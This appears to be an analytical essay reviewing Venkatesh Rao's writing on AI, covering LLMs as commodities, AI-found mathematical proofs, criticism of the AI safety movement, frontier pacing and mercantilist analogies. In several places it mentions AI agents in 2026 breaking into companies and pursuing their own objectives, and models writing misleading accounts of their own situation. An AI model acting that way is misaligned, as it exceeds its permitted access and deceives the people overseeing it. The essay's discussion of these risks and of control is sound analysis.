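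Half a year earlier, he had denied that there was anything it is like to be GPT-3. Strictly speaking, the two views are consistent, because both halves of his definition of personhood concern the human in the conversation, and he says personhood doesn't require consciousness. He also thinks that a text-only system lacks doubt, an awareness that its words may not match the world, and he still argues that the fullest kind of AI needs a body.

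Rao's 2022 and 2023 accounts conflict over whether thinking requires experience. His 2022 case against superintelligence depended on tying intelligence to experience, but in 2023 he says that text is all it takes to think. If a system can think without experience, the earlier case fails, and he doesn't mention this. He had also described internet text as a junk-heap that wasn't about anything. In 2023 he reports that when he meets people he first knew online, they are mostly as their writing had led him to expect, so their writing must have been about something.

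*Artificial intelligence and personhood* (Bownds, 2023) largely agreed with the essay but complained of its "logorrhea". Readers who commented on *Contraptions* were more divided. One suggested that many people have so little good company that they will become attached to anything that seems to listen attentively, and did not see this as a great revolution. The objection is fair because Rao's definition lets the most susceptible users decide who counts as a person. Another reader thought it would be fairly easy to build a chatbot that convinced people it was full of doubt.

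The part about doubt has still aged rather well. Rao's confident text-person, which can't notice when its story no longer matches the world, resembles the models behind the break-ins of 2026. But Anthropic's reruns suggest that those models did not simply lack the ability to notice.

### Coal, gold and potatoes

By 2025 Rao had moved from describing what chatbots are like to describing what they contain. *LLMs as Index Funds*, an essay he produced with an AI in about an hour, compares LLMs to funds that buy the whole stock market. The models deliver fluent, average language at low risk, and he calls them "incapable of charting new ground".

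In May 2026 Rao decided that the index fund comparison was too generous, because an index fund holds companies that differ from one another. *Commodity Intelligence* instead compares LLMs to a portfolio of coal, gold and potatoes, each a good whose units are interchangeable. He got the idea from a chatbot he was building from his old writing, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It kept talking knowledgeably about subjects he knows nothing about and doesn't care about, so he had to add filters modelled on his own ignorance and indifference to make it more interesting.

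Rao thinks knowledge becomes a commodity as it stops disturbing people, in three stages that he names after writers. In the Labatut stage, a new idea reaches a few unprepared people and may drive them mad, as happens to the scientists in Benjamín Labatut's fiction. In the Lovecraft stage, a larger and better prepared group explores the idea and finds it unsettling. By the Ballard stage, the idea has become banal and shapes everybody's life, whether or not they understand it. Rao says that AI trained on banal knowledge is reliable, while AI trained on knowledge that is still new and disturbing is fragile. He adds that physicists have no patience with cranks, but a chatbot will discuss advanced physics with anybody, so even old ideas now disorient some people, who encounter them unfiltered and alone.

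Rao supports the comparison with three ways in which LLMs get worse. They do worse outside their training data, as the world changes after training ends, and when developers train them on their own output without adding anything new, which researchers call model collapse. He finds these limits reassuring because people have similar ones, so nothing magical is going on. But AI doom doesn't require magic, since humans also do worse outside their experience and still helped drive the mammoth to extinction.

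Model collapse is hard to reconcile with Rao's 2021 essay, in which AlphaGo Zero had improved by learning from its own games. Rao's answer is that some fields are "unexpectedly playable", meaning they are regular enough for a system to make a lot of progress with what looks like too little information, even though they aren't closed games like chess. He mentions programming, protein folding and recovering three-dimensional shapes from photographs. When a field also has some independent test of success, a system can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass. This is a very large exception to the commodity theory, because in such fields an AI isn't limited to what people already know.

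Rao then criticizes the phrase "general intelligence". He says LLMs are general in the same sense as the "general knowledge" tested in a school quiz, which is knowledge that is generally available. In his view, believers confuse this with a universal, godlike intelligence, partly out of religious longing and partly because companies need a story to justify trillion-dollar investments. As evidence, he points to his chatbot, which is dull, and argues that a truly general intelligence could only have improved it.

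Ngo defines a general AI by the range of tasks it can do well, a definition that falls in the wide gap between a quiz champion and God. The chatbot is also poor evidence. It improved when Rao added the filters, which suggests that it had needed better direction. An actor who knows a lot of physics can still play a man who knows none if told to.

### Can digested knowledge explain new mathematics?

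Mathematics is a hard case for the commodity theory because a proof of an open problem is new knowledge. Rao discusses OpenAI's proof of a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in about 1946. He grants that the proof may have been beyond human mathematicians. But in his view the AI was still working with digested knowledge, because mathematicians had spent 80 years becoming familiar with the mathematics around the problem.

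*The Curiously Playable Universe* (Rao, 2026) gives a better version of this argument. It begins with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every proof. Each point in a Lean proof has a current state and a set of possible moves, and the checker accepts or rejects the result. A shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems that people have already worked out.

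An AI prover doesn't have to search every possible string of logical symbols, because it works on a "game board" that mathematicians spent a century making. Rao traces the board to David Hilbert's programme of formal axioms and to the twentieth-century habit of defining very general structures, such as groups, so that one theorem could serve many problems. He cautiously suggests that the prover owes a good part of its success to this board.

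On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with Claude. Rao's two essays from that month, "Descent into the Computational Sublime" (6 November) and "The Profligacy Principle" (16 November), don't address the proof because he published them before its release.

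Both of his explanations fit the proof, but too easily. Mathematicians had been digesting the problem for 167 years, and the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But any famous open problem has a long history of study, and number theorists had the same digested knowledge without finding a proof, so that knowledge can't explain why this attempt succeeded. Rao's older theory of Artificial Time does better, since a system that can try far more approaches than a person has an advantage over people who know the same things. Some of the new thinking may also have been human. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

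OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October 2026 among 372 mathematical results, is harder for Rao to explain. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does, which in practice means that no fast program can be expected to do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost unreadable and said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a recursive construction that was neither of the codes she would have expected.

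That doesn't sound like coal or potatoes, though the AI may have built the code from familiar parts. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI is merely combining known ideas and writing them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. Human mathematicians mostly combine known ideas too. If resting on digested knowledge makes a proof a commodity, nearly every theorem is one, and the theory no longer describes anything particular to AI. The result was also hard to predict from the state of the field. In January 2026, Gasarch still expected the conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years.

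Rao doesn't say what result would change his mind, but his theory suggests some tests. If LLMs depend on digested knowledge, their success should fall off sharply on new subjects with little literature. Researchers could also train a model only on texts written before some breakthrough and see whether it makes the same breakthrough. Barrier theorems, which prove that a certain family of techniques can't settle a question, offer a stricter test. Gasarch's example is a family of techniques that can't settle the P versus NP problem. An AI that settled such a question would need something outside the family, although that might be an old idea from elsewhere.

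The best test of Rao's division of labour comes from his own history of mathematics. He admires Alexander Grothendieck for inventing theories so broad that hard problems became easy within them. In Rao's terms, Grothendieck made boards, while AI has only played on them. If an AI devised a theory that mathematicians then adopted and used on other problems, the division would no longer hold. The strange new code is a candidate, but when Aaronson wrote, nobody had understood the AI's proof well enough to judge, and Moshkovitz suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

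Even if Rao is right about the boards, that is little comfort to people worried about AI doom. The subtitle of his September essay is "More of the universe appears to be more playable than we expected". Breaking into a computer is at least as playable as number theory, because the attacker can try something and quickly see whether it worked. Rao's old objection to extrapolating from Go, that it is a closed world, gets weaker each time an open field turns out to be playable. Politics still gives slow and unclear feedback, so on his theory AI should lag there, a more useful prediction than anything in "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism".

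## What does Rao say about the AI safety movement and about slowing AI down?

In September and October 2026, Rao shifted from writing about AI systems to writing about the people who argue about them. In five essays published over about six weeks, he criticised the AI safety movement and Microsoft, argued for slowing AI down, and explained AI panic as a kind of bad economics. The essays seem to have reached audiences of very different sizes. In late November, Rao's archive page showed 935 likes for "Cognitive Mercantilism", 314 for "EA Safety", and between 44 and 79 for each of the other three. Likes are only a rough sign of reach, and people also like essays they don't fully agree with.

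### Doubt within a model and doubt about it

"EA Safety" has the subtitle "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems", after an old programmers' joke about people who try to solve a problem with a clever tool and end up with two. For Rao, the second problem is the EA formation, which includes effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions), research on existential risk, AI governance and much of the surrounding philanthropy. The formation has no formal membership, so he won't argue about who belongs. He means anyone whose outlook these ideas have formed and who acts on it.

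Rao thinks the AI safety movement sees him as a mostly harmless clown, and he used to feel much the same about it. He takes it seriously now because it has grown so large, and because questions about AI that once interested an eccentric subculture now have huge economic consequences. Its aims of giving effectively, reasoning clearly and preventing catastrophe sound reasonable to him, and he wants to know how a movement built on them produced so much strange thinking and behaviour while gaining so much influence over the ethics of AI.

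He hypothesizes that both have the same cause. People in the formation reason about morality abstractly and formally, with little evidence, apply this reasoning to everything, and feel a strong duty to act on the results. These habits would do little harm in a school of philosophy, but effective altruists set out to redirect careers, institutions and money.

Rao's central criticism is that people in the movement are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. They will say that they are 60% confident rather than 80%, but they seldom question what counts as value, which futures matter, what counts as evidence, or who sets the priorities. Many of them label their posts with an "epistemic status", a short note on how sure they are. Sarah Perry, Rao's former co-writer, once used "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane" as her own label to parody the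 habit.

An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a donor can spend a sum on mosquito nets and save 200 people, or spend it on AI safety research and lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives, the research saves 10,000 lives on average. Even if the donor has overestimated its effect tenfold, it still saves 1,000, more than the nets do. But if the donor counts only the eight billion people now alive, the research saves eight lives on average, and the nets save more. The choice here depends on whether future lives count, which the donor can't settle by refining the probability.

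Work from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, fits Rao's description fairly well. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that there are many reasons to slow AI down and that they will focus on minimising existential risk. They worked out their proposals in less than a week and call them unpolished, but they don't defend their focus on existential risk. No article can defend everything it assumes, though, and the same group has argued for its picture of AI at great length elsewhere.

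Effective altruists could also reply that they do doubt their moral assumptions, and that some of them respond by weighting rival moral theories. Rao thinks some values have no common scale, and that the formation treats every such case as a problem for better analysis to solve when it should use its method less widely. He has a point about people who want one method to settle everything. But a foundation with one budget still has to choose between bed nets and AI research, and if it refuses to compare them, it will probably choose by habit or by who asked most persuasively.

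Rao's charge of "low-empiricism" is weaker, at least against AI safety. His analysis of the OpenAI incident, published two weeks before "EA Safety", relied on an investigation by METR, an organisation that his wide definition of the formation would surely include. Anthropic's reruns of its break-ins were also experiments, and they led the company to change its mind. Longtermist philosophy may be as short of evidence as Rao thinks, but he groups it with AI safety, a field that now produces much of the evidence he uses.

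Rao's criticism also applies to him. In 2022 he compared the chance of a dangerous superintelligence to the chance of discovering that ghosts are real, which shows very little doubt within his model and no doubt about the model itself. Even if he is right about how people in the movement think, that doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because people can reach a true conclusion by a bad method. The AI agents that broke into companies did so regardless of what anyone believed about the value of future lives.

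Treating so many people as one thing is also difficult because they disagree about the question Rao is asking, which is how much power the formation should have over AI. On LessWrong, rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, advises readers to ignore whatever AI companies say about the risks of AI, noting that the same chief executives signed a statement about extinction in 2023 and then sped up. In November 2026, Connor Williams made nearly the opposite complaint to Rao's, that effective altruism is too close to the AI companies to stop them. Both complaints could be right, since a movement may be able to shape how a company talks about morality without being able to make it give up a product.

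### Slow is smooth

On 13 September, four days before "EA Safety", Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), in which he sided with much of the AI safety movement on a practical question. The technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted the piece nine days later.

Frontier pacing means deliberately choosing how fast the most advanced AI develops. The current debate over it began in late July, when an open letter asked the US government to support international work on the necessary tools. More than 1,300 employees of the leading US AI companies signed it, according to the policy analysts Fist and Khan, and OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter by the political scientist Karpf (2026), shows that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on the same weekend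 as Rao's essay. The dates are consistent with Rao either answering Amodei or joining an argument that was already six weeks old.

Amodei wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He gives two reasons, and the first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. In a passage that rahulxyz quotes, he writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. He expects progress to keep seeming fast.

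Rao gives a different reason for slowing down. His subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that careful movements are quicker in the end because nobody has to repeat them. An accelerationist, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, can accept a slower pace this year if it means more progress over ten years. This argument doesn't require a belief in doom, or even in superintelligence, but it does require that mistakes cause long setbacks, which they can. Passenger travel by airship ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. A bad enough AI accident could lead to a ban that delays progress far longer than a few months of extra testing would.

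The label is surprising because Rao dismissed accelerationism as wishful in 2023. The advice fits better with his views that year, since pacing gives engineers time for the careful checks he praised.

If slowing down made AI safer but never made up for the lost time, Amodei's concern about control would still favour it, but the accelerationist would no longer have a reason to slow down. The two reasons also call for tracking different things. Someone who slows down to go faster in the long run should look for rework, accidents and public anger, which are fairly visible. Someone who slows down to keep control has to ask whether people still understand the systems, which is much harder to measure, as Anthropic found when its models wrote misleading accounts of their own situation.

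Agreeing to pace also leaves open what to do, because Rao's slogan would fit several quite different policies. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts progress and might restart it from a worse position. He compares pacing to flattening the curve in an epidemic, but says the main problem is that "no one knows what that means".

In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles that he wants in law. One would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days, at most about a quarter of that time, and that it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

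*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a stricter proposal, which would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. In the paper's worked example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover.

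This proposal might suit Rao better than Amodei's, even though it comes from people who fear what he thinks is nonsense. It would give ordinary users far more of the AI that already exists, while slowing the race to build the next one. An accelerationist who cares about what people do with AI could see that as a gain, though one who cares mainly about building more advanced AI would hate it.

Many critics doubt that AI companies should set the pace of AI development. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the harms worse, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei compares outside monitoring by METR to banking regulation, and Karpf replies that bank regulation works because the government can punish banks. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that the companies may be sincere but points out that a slower pace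 would also help them strategically, by giving them time to deal with problems their fast-improving models have created. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. The rise doesn't prove bad faith, but investors evidently didn't expect a 14-day wait to hurt the company.

There is less reason to suspect Rao's motives, since he has no frontier model to sell. But the AI companies' motives do matter for his policy. If slowing down really did speed up progress in the long run, the companies would have a selfish reason to do it, and nobody would need a law. They have mostly raced, perhaps because smooth progress benefits the whole industry while going first benefits one company. An accelerationist case for pacing therefore still needs somebody with the power to enforce it.

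### Intelligence as bullion

On 25 October, Rao returned to the subject of people who fear AI. *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026) draws on *The Relentless Revolution*, Joyce Appleby's 2010 history of capitalism. Rao takes four beliefs from her account of mercantilism, the economic outlook that came before capitalism in Europe, and replaces "wealth" with "intelligence" in each.

| Mercantilist belief about wealth | Counterpart about intelligence |
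|---|---|
| Wealth is finite and consists mainly of land, crops and precious metals. One nation's gain is another's loss. | Intelligence is a fixed stock in human brains. Countries and companies should compete for the best brains and hoard what they produce. |
| The poor are ignorant and unruly, so elites must rule them by force. | Less intelligent people will misuse intelligence or fall for nonsense, so cognitive elites must regulate them. |
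| Wealth comes from controlling supply. The poor hardly matter as customers. | Controlling the supply of intelligence and keeping its price high is what counts. Ordinary people passively consume what elites offer. |
| Most people are fit only for farm work and would otherwise be useless mouths. | Most people are fit only for low-grade mental work. Automating it would leave billions of useless minds. |

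Rao answers the fourth belief with an analogy to farming. About 80% of people once worked the land, and in rich countries a tiny minority now does. The rest found other things to do rather than becoming useless mouths, and they eat better. Rao says he can barely keep a houseplant alive, but this hardly matters because he can buy a wide variety of food. He suggests that people may likewise be able to consume a lot of intelligence without producing much of it.

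He adds that new things to buy can change how people live. As trade grew, ordinary Britons developed a taste for tobacco, tea, sugar and bright Indian cottons. According to Appleby, they went from working about 250 days a year to about 300, largely by choice, before the Industrial Revolution. An economist who saw the poor only as labour would have missed this change, and Rao argues that people who see the public only as labour for AI to replace may be missing something similar.

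This is a good reply to anyone who assumes there is a fixed amount of thinking to be done, but it is weaker on wages. Rao can buy food he didn't grow because he earns money from writing and consulting, which are both ways of producing intelligence. Displaced farm workers moved to factories and offices, where they did things that a plough or a tractor couldn't. If AI can do most of the new jobs as well as the old ones, people will need some other way to pay for the intelligence they want to consume. New demand can create work, as it has in the past, but that doesn't guarantee that humans will be hired to do it.

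The comparison is strongest on elite control. Governments and companies could well decide that the best AI is too dangerous for the public and keep it for themselves, probably claiming to act for the public's good. This concern is in some tension with Rao's support for pacing, since any authority strong enough to slow frontier AI development could also decide who gets to use the technology. The two positions are compatible if pacing applies only to building new models, and existing ones stay cheap and widely available.

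The farming analogy doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI. Wheat doesn't plan, so farmers never had to worry that a better crop would escape their control and pursue its own objectives, whereas the AI agents of 2026 did something rather like that. Doomers also don't hold the first mercantilist belief. They expect intelligence to become extremely abundant, and they are afraid because they expect most of it to be outside human heads.

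In the same essay, Rao makes a better comparison, to market capitalism. He regards it as the first planetary intelligence, a system that nobody designed as a whole and that changed the entire world. That is much closer to what worries people about AI, but it is not especially comforting. Enslaved people in the Americas grew much of the tobacco and sugar that British shoppers came to want. The system made consumers richer while it treated other people as equipment, and ending that treatment took political movements, laws and wars. So a planetary intelligence can do enormous good and still need controlling.

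### Mitochondria and Microsoft

In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, published on 12 September 2026, Rao suggests that human culture is going through a change similar to the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago, with AI as the nucleus and humans as the mitochondria. In that transition, a simple cell entered a permanent partnership with a bacterium that was very good at producing energy, and the bacterium's descendants became mitochondria. The cell's genes also came to sit inside a nucleus, though biologists still don't know the order of events. The new kind of cell eventually gave rise to mushrooms, whales and people.

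He offers this as a cure for "premature ontogenic closure", meaning arguing about whether AI will be good or bad before working out what it is. He thinks most people still picture AI as a powerful computer that may turn into a mind in a box, like HAL 9000 or Skynet. That picture comes from the mid-twentieth century. Words such as "super" and "general" remind him of epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. He says LLMs came out of human culture and still depend on it, since people wrote the training material, human institutions set the goals, and human networks carry the results.

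Rao now describes the internet as a store of "human thought", full of arguments, jokes, tutorials and fan fiction, which is a large improvement on his 2022 description of it as a junk-heap. But coming from human culture doesn't make AI safe. That culture also produced every army, and people within it deceive and harm one another all the time. Rao partly concedes this when he calls both AI and humanity "crooked timber", Kant's phrase for material from which nobody can make anything quite straight.

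A week later, in the subtitle of "Humanism without (All) Humans" (19 September), Rao accused "Microsoft Humanism" of putting corporate power behind bad philosophies of AI. Five days earlier Microsoft had released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets limits on how its own models may behave. Its core idea is that people matter more than AI, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. The software developer Reece (2026) liked the code and read it as rejecting the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. Rao, who calls himself "unapologetically anti-humanist" but not anti-human, had just proposed that AI might take the central place.

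The biology suggests what that could mean for people. Mitochondria have been very successful, in that nearly every complex cell contains them, but they have lost most of their genes, many of them to the nucleus, and can no longer live on their own. They would give a doomer an excellent illustration of how humans could be permanently disempowered without being killed. Rao says the prospect isn't obviously good or bad, but he suspects some future with humans off-centre is unavoidable, which puts him closer to the doomers than to Microsoft on that question.
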